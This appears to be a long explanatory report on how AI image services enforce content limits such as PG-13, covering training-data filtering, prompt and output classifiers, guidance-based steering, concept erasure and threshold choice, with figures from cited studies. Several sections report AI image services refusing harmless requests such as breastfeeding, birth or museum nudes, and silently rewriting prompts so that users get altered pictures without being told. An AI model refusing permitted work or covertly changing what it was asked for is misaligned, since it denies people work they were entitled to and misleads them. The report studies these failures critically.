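Suppose someone asks a service with a PG-13 limit for "a medieval surgeon treating a wounded soldier". A PG-13 film could show some blood in this scene, but a close view of an open wound would usually result in an R rating. The prompt doesn't determine how graphic the image will be, so the service can't judge the request by its words alone.

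### Removing harmful training images

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. Developers run classifiers over the images they have collected and discard those that score above a threshold for harmful content. A model trained on few images of open wounds is less likely to generate them.

OpenAI used classifiers in this way for ChatGPT Images 2.5, to "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive material. That wording means some may remain. Removing such material also can't stop a model from combining harmless elements into a harmful picture, as Friedrich and colleagues suspected their model did.

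In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google (2023) tested a diffusion model after removing from its training data the sexually explicit and violent images that automatic labels could identify. They generated four images from each of 10,226 prompts, or 40,904 in all. They had designed 5,638 of the prompts to provoke many kinds of harmful output, including 203 that sought explicit sexual content and 283 that sought graphic violence.

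Classifiers scored each of the 40,904 images from 0 to 1 for violence and for sexual content. About 95% of the images scored below 0.09 for sexual content. Too few were violent for a chart of the whole set to be useful, so the researchers looked separately at the 1,132 images whose prompts sought violence. High violence scores were rare even among these.

Hao and colleagues credit the filtered training data for both results, but the result for sexual content is weak evidence. Only 812 of the images, or 2%, came from prompts that sought explicit content. Even if all 812 had scored 1, 95% of the images could still have scored 0.09 or lower. The violence result is stronger evidence because it covers only images from violent prompts.

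Neither result isolates the effect of the training data, because the researchers did not run the same prompts on a model trained without filtering. In their test of hate symbols, a detector found none in the generated images, and a manual check of 100 images also found none, yet the researchers mention removing only sexual and violent training images. The model may simply have been bad at drawing hate symbols, and the same may be true of wounds.

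Changing the training data is also slow, because the developer has to filter a huge collection again and retrain the model. Filters on prompts and finished pictures are quicker to change, so Hao and colleagues concentrated on them.

### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter checks a prompt for words on a banned list. It is fast and cheap, and a company can easily explain its decisions, but it doesn't account for context. Banning "wounded" would block the prompt about the surgeon and a request for a wounded bird in a children's story. If the word were allowed, gory requests written in ordinary language would get through. Schramowski and colleagues ran into this problem with a text classifier, which labeled almost none of their prompts toxic even though many of the resulting pictures were harmful.

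A language model can evaluate the whole sentence. The service gives it a written policy and the prompt, and it returns a decision to allow or refuse. It could allow the surgeon because the scene is about medical treatment, and refuse a request that dwells on the injury. Its decisions depend heavily on how clearly the company has written the policy. If the policy is only "keep pictures PG-13", the model has to infer how much blood that allows, and its decisions may differ for similar prompts.

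In April 2026, OpenAI described text classifiers that checked requests to Images 2.0. For Images 2.5, it describes a large language model that checks requests against policy before they reach the image generator.

A smaller company can use another company's filter instead of building its own. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that other developers can use on text and images. The model returns an overall verdict and a score and verdict for each category of harm. If a prompt includes a picture, the model also indicates whether the text or the picture triggered each category.

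A prompt filter cannot detect harm that the image model adds later. For example, Shane Jones says that Copilot Designer sometimes responded to the prompt "car accident" with an image of a sexually objectified woman. Even a perfect prompt filter would have allowed that prompt, because the request is reasonable.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can change a risky request instead of refusing it. A language model might rewrite the surgeon prompt to specify a clean bandage, a calm patient and a shirt. The image model then has fewer details to fill in, and the user still gets a picture.

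Rewriting a prompt can defeat the user's purpose. A historian who wants an accurate picture of medieval surgery would get a sanitized one, perhaps without learning why. Rewriting can also introduce graphic content. Many systems use a rewriter mainly to add detail to short prompts, and a detailed description of a battlefield hospital could easily include blood that the user never mentioned.

A careful service checks the rewritten prompt as well as the original. OpenAI's safeguards for Images 2.5 do this with a second check, which covers all the text and images that the generator receives.

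### Steering the model during generation

Some safeguards act inside the image model. Most diffusion models already use a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

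guided estimate = ε̂(z, t) + s · [ε̂(z, t, c) − ε̂(z, t)]

As in the training formula, z is the noisy grid, t is the noise level and c is the prompt in numerical form. The estimate without a prompt is ε̂(z, t), and the guidance scale s is a number that controls how strongly the prompt affects the result.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the early method that Schramowski and colleagues proposed, adds a third estimate. The network also estimates the noise for a description of unsafe content, u, which lists terms such as violence, nudity and suicide. The program subtracts the pull toward that content:

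safe estimate = ε̂(z, t) + s · [ε̂(z, t, c) − ε̂(z, t) − μ · (ε̂(z, t, u) − ε̂(z, t))]

The weight μ controls how strongly the program pushes away from the unsafe description u. For example, suppose the estimates for one number in the grid are 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the unsafe description. With s = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With μ = 0.5, the safe version gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.95. The program still moves in the direction of the prompt, but only a third as far.

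If μ were 1, the result would be −0.55, and the program would move away from what the user asked for. The method therefore calculates μ separately for each number in the grid and sets it to zero where the prompt is not leading toward the unsafe content. It can also wait a few steps before steering, which preserves more of the original composition but removes less of the unsafe content.

In the surgeon example, this might replace an open wound with a bandage while keeping the tent, the tools and the two men. The method needs no retraining, but it only steers the image away from content that u describes and that the model associates with those words. The third estimate also adds computing time to every step.

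The formula also assumes a model that estimates noise, but it adapts easily to flow matching, where the network estimates a direction of movement instead. An autoregressive model doesn't estimate noise, so a developer would have to adjust the probabilities of the next piece of the picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's switch from DALL·E, which used diffusion, to an autoregressive image generator inside GPT-4o. The safeguards OpenAI lists for Images 2.5 all check inputs and outputs, and none of them steers generation in this way.

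### Erasing a concept

Guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged. Concept erasure alters them, so that the model no longer readily produces a particular kind of content. In one common version, the developer keeps the original model as a reference and trains a copy. When the copy receives the unwanted concept u, training pushes its estimate toward this target:

target = ε̂(z, t) − η · [ε̂(z, t, u) − ε̂(z, t)]

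The reference model supplies both estimates on the right side of the equation, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The minus sign reverses ordinary guidance, so after training, a prompt for u steers the copy away from u. This requires no extra computation when a user generates an image.

Removing a concept from a model can also make permitted pictures worse, because the same weights help produce many kinds of content. Removing "blood" may make the model worse at drawing red paint or surgery, and removing "nudity" may make it worse at drawing statues and swimmers. If a surgeon asked for a picture of an injured soldier, the model might draw one who looks asleep.

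Developers can limit this damage by also training the copy to keep its estimates close to the original model's on permitted prompts. Giving this goal more weight protects more ordinary pictures but can leave more of the unwanted concept in place. A fair test of an erasure method therefore has to measure both how often banned content still appears and how much permitted pictures have changed.

Erasure also affects every user equally. A company can relax a filter for a medical publisher by changing one number, but it would need a different set of weights to let that publisher generate images of wounds again.

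Hao and colleagues mention another way to alter the weights, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's output guide further training. This can discourage content that raters dislike without a developer having to name the concept, but only if the raters have seen enough examples of it.

### Checking the finished picture

An image classifier can examine the picture itself, which no earlier safeguard can do. It first converts the picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP, a model that places text and pictures in the same numerical space, produces vectors with hundreds of numbers. Pictures with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.

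A filter can store one vector for each forbidden concept and compare it with the picture's vector using cosine similarity:

similarity(v, k) = (v · k) / (‖v‖ ‖k‖)

In this formula, v is the picture's vector and k is the concept's. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The service blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

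A toy example with three numbers per vector shows the calculation. All the vectors have length 1, so the formula's denominator is 1 and can be ignored.

| | Vector | Similarity to the picture | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the surgeon | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | | | |
| "Gore" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 | 0.90 | Block |
| "Nudity" | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0.224 + 0 ≈ 0.22 | 0.90 | Allow |

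Real similarities between pictures and phrases tend to be much lower than 0.96, so real thresholds are lower too.

Stable Diffusion has an optional safety checker. *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the university research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, lists CLIP as the checker's parent model and describes its use as identifying NSFW images. Many other entries, including the developer's name, read "More information needed". The card also repeats a statement from CLIP's developers that they intended CLIP mainly for AI researchers. Hao and colleagues cite an earlier test of the checker by Rando and others, who called for clearer documentation and for attention to violence and gore.

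Other classifiers learn from labeled examples instead of storing a vector for each concept. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes one that the moderation company offers with Thorn, a child-safety organization, to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The software converts an image into a vector, permanently deletes the image, and classifies the vector, so Hive never stores illegal pictures. It returns a confidence score for each class, and the scores add up to 1.

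For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a larger "safety reasoning model" that accepts text and images and is trained to judge a user's intent. Such a model can use the prompt, so it has a better chance of distinguishing surgery from torture.

A classifier can't tell from an image whether a person in it agreed to appear, and it may not recognize a private individual as a real person. It may also give a low score to a bloodless picture that romanticizes suicide.

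### Checking uploaded pictures

Many services also let users upload a picture and ask for changes, so the company can check the upload too. OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known CSAM. Hash matching can only find images that someone has already identified, so it is little help with newly generated ones. OpenAI has also used Thorn's classifier to look for new CSAM.

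On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for this purpose, free to vetted organizations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects it to flag 48% fewer uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. Each flagged image would then be about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9), which would save human reviewers much distressing work.

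OpenAI published test results along with the tool. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because other organizations need such figures to decide where to set a threshold and when to involve a human reviewer. In these tests, the classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with at least 84% for the other racial groups reported.

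### Turning PG-13 into thresholds

No standard classifier returns a score for "PG-13". A service that wants to apply the rating automatically has to divide it into features that a machine can score, then choose a threshold for each:

| Part of the limit | Usually within PG-13 | Usually beyond PG-13 | What the score has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Some blood on a face or bandage | An open wound or gore | Amount, realism and detail |
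| Nudity | A non-sexual view of a bare backside | Nudity in a sexual scene | Which body parts are bare, and whether the scene is sexual |
| Suicide and self-harm | A strongly implied suicide without graphic detail | The act of suicide, or a graphic aftermath | Whether the person caused the injury, and how much of it is visible |

The service can then block a picture if any of the three scores exceeds its threshold. If the thresholds were 0.6 for blood, 0.3 for nudity and 0.2 for self-harm, a picture with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 would pass. If its self-harm score rose to 0.21, the service would block it. The thresholds can differ because the classifiers make different mistakes and the company may worry more about one kind of harm than another.

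Scores are also difficult to use because they often measure the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the content. A sharp picture of a nosebleed could score 0.99 for "contains blood", while a dim picture of a massacre could score 0.7. No threshold would allow the nosebleed and block the massacre. The service would need a classifier trained on pictures labeled by severity, for example with the none, mild, moderate and extreme ratings that Giakoumoglou and colleagues collected.

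A total ban is easier to automate than a PG-13 limit. A classifier can enforce Midjourney's written rule against blood just by detecting blood, but to enforce PG-13 it would also have to determine whether there is too much.

To choose a threshold for blood, a company could have people label a few hundred generated pictures as within or beyond PG-13, then see how well each possible threshold separates them. Suppose 100 pictures are within the limit and 100 are beyond it:

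| Threshold | Beyond PG-13: blocked | Within PG-13: blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 3 |

These figures are invented, and there is no correct threshold. A company might choose 0.3 for a children's drawing app and accept many mistaken refusals, but choose 0.8 for a film-makers' tool. Film raters don't have to set a threshold, because they decide each film separately.

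Hao and colleagues propose basing the threshold on the scores that a model's images receive. In their example, a service would block the 5% of images with the highest sexual-content scores, which would put the threshold at about 0.09, far below a conventional value such as 0.5. This is a sensible starting point, but it would make little sense as a permanent rule, because 5% of typical images would be blocked even if all of them were harmless.

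The same threshold can affect groups differently. When prompts for pictures of people did not mention gender, the 5% rule would have blocked 4.8% of pictures of feminine-looking people and 3.1% of pictures of masculine-looking people. When pairs of prompts differed only in naming a woman or a man, it would have blocked 1.2% of the pictures from prompts naming a woman and 2.4% from prompts naming a man. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group its filter disadvantages, depending on which prompts it tested.

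Company employees usually make these choices, and users rarely learn what they chose. A business that uses OpenAI's moderation model has more control than an ordinary user. OpenAI decides when a category is flagged, but the business also receives the category's score and can set its own stricter or looser threshold. Parents don't help set these thresholds, although the film rating exists to reflect their views.

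### What OpenAI reports about Images 2.5

The surgeon request would go through at least three checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5. A language model would compare it with OpenAI's policies. If it passed, the safety reasoning model would check everything the image generator was about to receive, and later the finished picture. A violation at any point would stop the request.

OpenAI tested this whole system with prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. For Sunburst, the results in three categories were:

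| Prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| All categories tested | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Safety against sexual prompts depended mostly on the checks, since only about one in ten of those prompts led to a safe picture. Five out of six violent prompts led to a safe picture, but that doesn't prove the model avoids violence, because OpenAI judged the pictures by its own policies, which set no PG-13 limit for adults. A picture of a bloody battle could count as safe in this test and still be too strong for a PG-13 service.

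Flare showed unsafe pictures for 1.41% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for the older Images 2.0. None of the differences from Images 2.0 on this measure was statistically significant. Some categories were also small. The results for sexual content are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single picture.

OpenAI combines all its checks in the "blocked" column, so outsiders can't tell how much each one contributes. If a prompt check and a picture check each missed 10% of violations and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 1%. Checks that apply the same written policy would miss more, because they share its gaps. For example, if the policy didn't list starvation as a form of self-harm, both checks might let pictures of it through.

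OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's users generate 4 billion images a week. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 278,000 full-time reviewers, so human review is realistic only for samples, appeals and images that software has flagged.

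### Warnings, bans and user reports

A company can also act against the user's account. OpenAI, for example, escalates its response when people try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT first interrupts the user with a warning that explains the consequences and suggests sources of help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes these interventions as a way to direct people toward help as well as stop them.

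Most violations of a PG-13 limit are far less serious, and services need to be more careful about penalizing them. Harmless prompts sometimes produce harmful pictures, as when a picture of a surgeon comes out too bloody, so a system that counted every blocked picture against the user could ban people who had done nothing wrong. Prompts are better evidence of intent than pictures. For example, someone who rephrases a refused request 20 times is probably trying to get around the rule.

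User reports can reveal problems that every automatic check missed, but only if someone sees the picture and objects to it. Reporting works best in a public gallery, because in a private account the only viewer is often the person who asked for the picture, and someone who wanted a forbidden picture has little reason to report it.

Midjourney asks users to delete pictures that break its rules, but this has the same weakness. Deleting a picture can stop it from spreading, but the user has already seen it. People also delete pictures because they are ugly or dull, so unless Midjourney asks for a reason, it can learn little from a deletion about whether its safeguards failed.

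### How little Midjourney discloses

Midjourney's guidelines mention an automatic filter and penalties for users but give no thresholds. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, gave the company zero on all 20 questions about data. Midjourney had disclosed nothing about how it acquired or processed its training images, so outsiders don't know whether it removed gory or sexual images before training.

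A company has good reason to keep its exact thresholds secret, because people could use them to make pictures that narrowly pass the filter, but that doesn't justify withholding everything else. OpenAI doesn't reveal its thresholds but does publish the share of test prompts that produced unsafe pictures. Comparable figures from Midjourney would give parents some evidence of how closely it keeps to PG-13.

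## How much harmful content do the filters miss, and what do they block by mistake?

In an October 2026 test, three moderation tools missed 29% to 80% of sexual images and 35% to 85% of self-harm images. Image services also refuse many harmless requests, particularly for art and for pictures of illness and women's bodies. Error rates vary too much between tools, services and sets of prompts for a single figure to describe how well filters work.

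### How three moderation tools compared with human raters

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation model, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma on the 1,500 generated images that people had rated for their study. They set the threshold at 0.5 and again counted mild harm as harmful.

| Tool | Sexual: precision | Sexual: recall | Violence: precision | Violence: recall | Self-harm: precision | Self-harm: recall |
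|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.2% | 30.4% | 93.4% | 68.6% | 93.3% | 14.9% |
| Amazon | 64.7% | 70.7% | 93.7% | 63.4% | 17.5% | 64.9% |
| Google | 10.0% | 20.1% | 59.3% | 37.2% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

OpenAI's tool caught three out of ten sexual images, and its flags were almost always right. Amazon's caught seven out of ten, but about a third of its flags were false alarms. Google's tool did no better than guessing.

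Self-harm images were harder to detect. OpenAI's tool missed more than five in six of them. Amazon's found most of them, but more than four in five of the images it flagged for self-harm did not show it. Both tools were much more dependable on violence, though each missed about a third of violent images.

Some of the misses would not matter to a service with a PG-13 limit. The raters' guidelines give a suggestive pose without nudity as an example of mild sexual content, and a PG-13 film could probably include one. If mild images count as harmless, recall for sexual images rises to 82% for Amazon's tool but only 44% for OpenAI's. Recall for self-harm images rises only to 20% for OpenAI's tool.

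Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the tools were trained mainly on real photographs and perform worse on generated ones. Some of the self-harm images that all three tools missed were visual metaphors, but others showed unmistakable self-injury. The tools did even worse on images of harmful stereotypes, and Amazon's tool flagged none of these.

These are not the error rates of ChatGPT or any other image service. A company can combine several checks, choose its own thresholds and give a filter the user's prompt as well as the picture. The results are most relevant to smaller services that rely on a ready-made tool.

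### Why a tool can rank images well and still miss most of them

Despite its low recall on self-harm, OpenAI's tool can usually tell self-harm images from others. Its AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen self-harm image had a 95% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen image without self-harm. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would reach 1.

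This happened because the tool gave most self-harm images low scores and other images even lower ones. If a self-harm image scores 0.3 and a picture of a garden scores 0.02, the tool has ranked them correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 flags neither.

A lower threshold would catch more self-harm images. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 94 such images, of which the tool caught 14 with one false alarm. Its precision averaged about 66% across all levels of recall. For the average to be that high, some threshold must catch at least a third of the self-harm images, roughly twice as many as the tool caught, with at most half of the flags being false alarms.

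Catching nearly all self-harm images would cause many more false alarms. An AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of the other images score higher than a self-harm image. For the self-harm images that are hardest to detect, that share is much higher. Suppose a service produces 10,000 images, ten of which show self-harm. A threshold low enough to flag 5% of the rest would cause about 500 false alarms and catch at most ten self-harm images.

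### Why most flags could be false alarms in ordinary use

Precision in the October 2026 test also depended on an unusual mix of images. About 12% were sexual, because many of the prompts asked for sexual content. On most services, the share from ordinary users would be lower.

The percentages for Amazon's tool fit 184 sexual images and 1,316 others. The tool correctly flagged 130 of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 71 of the others, a false-alarm rate of about 5.4% (71 ÷ 1,316). The next table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 10,000 images to show the effect on precision.

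| Share of images that are sexual | Sexual images | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3%, as in the test | 1,227 | 867 | 473 | 65% |
| 1% | 100 | 71 | 534 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 539 | 1.3% |

The tool has the same error rates in all three rows. But if only 1% of the images were sexual, nearly nine out of ten blocked images would be harmless, and human reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

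OpenAI's tool would do better on this measure. It wrongly flagged only one non-sexual image in the test, so its precision would be about 80% if 1% of images were sexual. But one false alarm is too few for a firm estimate, and at the low end of the study's margin of error, precision would be a little over half. The tool would also miss 70 of the 100 sexual images.

The 5.4% false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary pictures. Many of the non-sexual images in the test came from prompts for gore, self-harm or stereotypes, and landscapes and birthday cards might be easier to classify correctly. But a service popular with sports photographers or swimwear designers could have a higher rate than the one in the test.

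One way to miss less harmful content is to use several classifiers and reject whatever any of them flags. *MONET* (2026), which describes a public collection of training images, reports removing 1.19 million images this way with three classifiers. The developers accepted some mistaken removals in order to miss fewer harmful images. This is a reasonable choice for training data, because 118.6 million images remained. A mistaken flag is more noticeable in an image service, because a person doesn't get the picture they asked for.

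### Harmful images without blood or nudity

Even a filter that detected every wound and naked body would miss some dangerous images. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies images that are harmful because of what they help people do or believe, such as forged records, diagrams of dangerous procedures, and a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medication.

Researchers sent 669 requests for harmful images to 11 recent image generators, which refused only 2.45% on average. The highest refusal rate was 5.38%, for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. They then tested five safety classifiers on 500 of the resulting images, which people had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless images of similar kinds.

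The five classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images. Google's ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished between the two. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful images when it received only the picture and 43% when it also received the prompt. Without a prompt showing what the user wanted, a harmful poster about medication may look like any other health leaflet.

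Zhu and colleagues also built a method that checks separately for risky subject matter, real potential for harm and visual features that support the harm. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it caught 90.8% of the harmful images and raised no false alarms. That is a large improvement, but the method had an advantage on this test because it uses the same five categories of harm that the researchers used to write the prompts. Zero false alarms among 200 images is also consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%. If 1% of a service's images were harmful, that rate would produce more false alarms than correct flags.

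A test of whole services found large differences between them. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (2026), published in *Public Health Reports* in February, covered ten image generators and two video generators. The requests had five themes:

- Presenting sunbeds as safe
- Stigmatizing overweight people
- Presenting alcohol as safe during pregnancy
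- Making vaping look healthy
- Making smoking look cool to teenagers

The researchers wrote ten versions of each request and sent each one twice to every image generator, making 1,000 attempts. Two reviewers judged the results independently, and a third settled disagreements. Overall, 52% of the attempts produced potentially harmful images. The rate ranged from 43% for alcohol in pregnancy to 64% for vaping, and from 0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve. Of the two video generators, Sora produced potentially harmful videos in 52% of attempts and Flow in 30%.

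Not all of these are filter failures. A picture of a healthy-looking adult with a vape contains nothing that Midjourney's rules list as banned, and many people would accept it in a PG-13 film. In such cases, the researchers are objecting to the company's rules. The result for ChatGPT shows that a service can block these requests, but the test included no harmless requests on the same subjects, such as one for an anti-smoking poster, which ChatGPT might also have refused.

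Current safeguards probably fail more often for people trying to get harmful images than for ordinary users, because prompts worded to evade them still often succeed.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

Over-blocking is harder to study than missed content, because someone has to write requests that sound dangerous but are not. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write thousands of them, such as a request for a firework tutorial set in the video game *Minecraft*. They tested four models, one of them through two routes, with 1,800 of these prompts and 1,785 harmful counterparts. The models are now old, but the study is still useful because it measured both kinds of error.

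The last column of the table shows how often a harmful prompt led to a refusal or a harmless picture. The other columns show how often each system refused a harmless prompt.

| System | Harmless, all categories | Harmless, sexual | Harmless, violence | Harmless, self-harm | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 67.4% |
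| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 35.0% | 62.2% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 32.5% | 18.0% | 57.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 19.5% |

An ordinary user would have seen far fewer refusals, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another AI model tended to refuse and set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest level. Some refusals may also have been correct, since automatic judges rated between 5% and 11% of the pictures that the systems did produce for the "harmless" prompts as harmful.

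FLUX1.1 Pro had the clearest problem with violence, refusing 97% of the harmful prompts in that category but also 86.5% of the harmless ones. Both FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones.

In general, the systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues believe that the two versions of DALL-E 3 used the same filters, with stricter settings in ChatGPT. If so, the stricter settings raised safe responses by 15 percentage points but also raised refusals of harmless prompts by 33 points.

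But companies can sometimes reduce both errors at once. The developer version of DALL-E 3 was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. Cheng and colleagues credit its filter, which is based on a language model. This means that a strict threshold partly makes up for the lack of a good filter.

One study found that automatically rewriting harmless prompts reduced refusals but often changed the prompts' meaning. Only 66% of the rewritten prompts about sexual subjects kept their original meaning, as did 44% of those about illegal activities.

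### Art, illness and women's bodies

Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) documented mistaken refusals in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote 161 prompts about people and subjects that often attract stigma, and tried each once on Midjourney, three Stability AI models and DALL-E 3 in Microsoft's Image Creator. The services blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts.

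The models handled requests about women's health badly. Every model except Midjourney refused to show a baby breastfeeding. Only DALL-E 3 produced any pictures of a person giving birth, and those were wrong. Midjourney refused a prompt about menstruation. Four of the five models refused to draw a pole dancer, though pole dancing is a legal occupation, while none refused to draw a mafia boss.

Every model also refused every prompt that contained the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. This fits Midjourney's written ban on nudity, but Stability AI's guidelines at the time mentioned only explicit nudity, so its models were stricter than its rules. The refusals most likely came from a list of banned words, because a filter that assessed the whole prompt would probably have allowed the museum scene.

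The refusals to depict illness were less clear-cut. Some models restricted pictures of people with severe acne, obesity or syphilis, and it is hard to see whom that protects. Every model except Midjourney refused to show a person with anorexia. A magazine might want that picture for an article about treatment, but someone with an eating disorder might use it as motivation to lose weight. A cautious company could defend that refusal more easily than the one about acne.

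Riccio and colleagues argue that such refusals add to the stigma. If image services will not show birth, menstruation or larger bodies, people may come to see them as shameful, and those affected become less visible. But the researchers also acknowledge that generated pictures of an illness could suggest that everyone who has it looks the same.

Their results are better evidence of particular failures than of an overall failure rate. They chose subjects where they expected trouble and did not repeat prompts to see whether refusals were consistent. They also found Midjourney hard to test because researchers who kept entering rejected prompts risked a ban.

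### What happens to users after a mistaken block

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, presented at the computer security conference USENIX Security, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined company rules and users' experiences. To study the rules, they read the policies of 14 American AI services that generate text, images or both.

Most of the companies did not explain what a user could do about a mistake. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, mostly for restricted accounts rather than blocked pictures. Five explained how to report harmful output in general. Twelve held users responsible for what they entered and what the service produced.

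For the second part, the researchers searched Reddit for posts about moderation in creative work. They found 1,123 relevant posts and analyzed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six services, including Midjourney, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

The researchers found that users of five of the six services complained about harmless requests being blocked. One person found that DALL-E 3 would not accept "headshot" in a request for a portrait. Another asked for pencil sketches of foxes, but the filter blocked one of the four and ChatGPT could not explain why. Users of all six services said that moderation ignored the context of creative work and stopped them from making horror and fantasy scenes that were "perfectly acceptable on network TV".

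Getting a decision reversed could be slow or impossible. A person whom OpenAI banned over DALL-E said it took five months to recover the account. A Midjourney user who appealed received another automatic message saying that the prompt probably broke the rules. Someone else received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using DALL-E 3. Tests of refusal rates would not measure this effect, because they count only the requests people make.

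The researchers also found many examples of filters stopping pornography, scams and hate speech, and users of three services said they were grateful for this. One wrote about a blocked request for pornography, "I'm really glad this sort of thing wasn't available in my teens".

Reddit posts cannot show how common mistaken blocks are. People are more likely to write about a refusal than about a successful request, and they may describe their requests as more innocent than they were. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier and include complaints about written text. Gao and colleagues provide stronger evidence about appeals because they could check the companies' policies directly.

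### Differences between services, weeks and languages

Users in that study also complained that filters were inconsistent, and an experiment supports them. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts and sent the same prompts to three services every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 14.8% and StarryAI, a smaller service, blocked none.

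OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares of prompts but rarely the same ones. Their decisions to block overlapped in only about 10% of cases, little or no more than expected by chance from two unrelated filters. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a slightly reworded version only a quarter of the time.

Stability AI blocked almost none of the prompts until two weeks before the election, then blocked about 64% of them until two weeks after the vote. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's published policy. A test in mid-October would therefore have led to a very different conclusion from one at the end of the month.

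Block rates also don't count moderation that happens without a refusal, such as prompt rewriting. Every prompt in the experiment named a politician, but after OpenAI's automatic rewriting, only 1% still did. A user could ask for a particular senator and get a picture of a generic man in a suit, without learning that the service had changed the prompt.

The experiment concerned politics, so it does not show how consistently these services handled violence or nudity. All the figures describe the services as they were in 2024, but they are still a good reason to distrust any comparison based on a single day's testing.

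The language of the prompt made a difference in 2024 too. Pladet (2024) wrote sexual and violent prompts in English and Dutch for *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The table shows how often two systems blocked the plainly worded sexual prompts.

| System | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 58% | 11% |
| DALL-E 3 | 95% | 94% |

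DALL-E 3 translated prompts into English before using them, which probably explains why its block rates were so close. Pladet found that lower block rates did not generally mean more unsafe pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker examines the finished image, so its larger gap may have arisen because the model understood Dutch less well and drew fewer explicit pictures for the checker to block. The checker blocked no violent prompts in either language.

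There is little more recent evidence on differences between languages. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used only English prompts and warn that the images and the moderation may differ in other languages. A parent in the Netherlands therefore cannot assume that results from English tests apply to a child who writes in Dutch.

### The case for stricter filters and the case against

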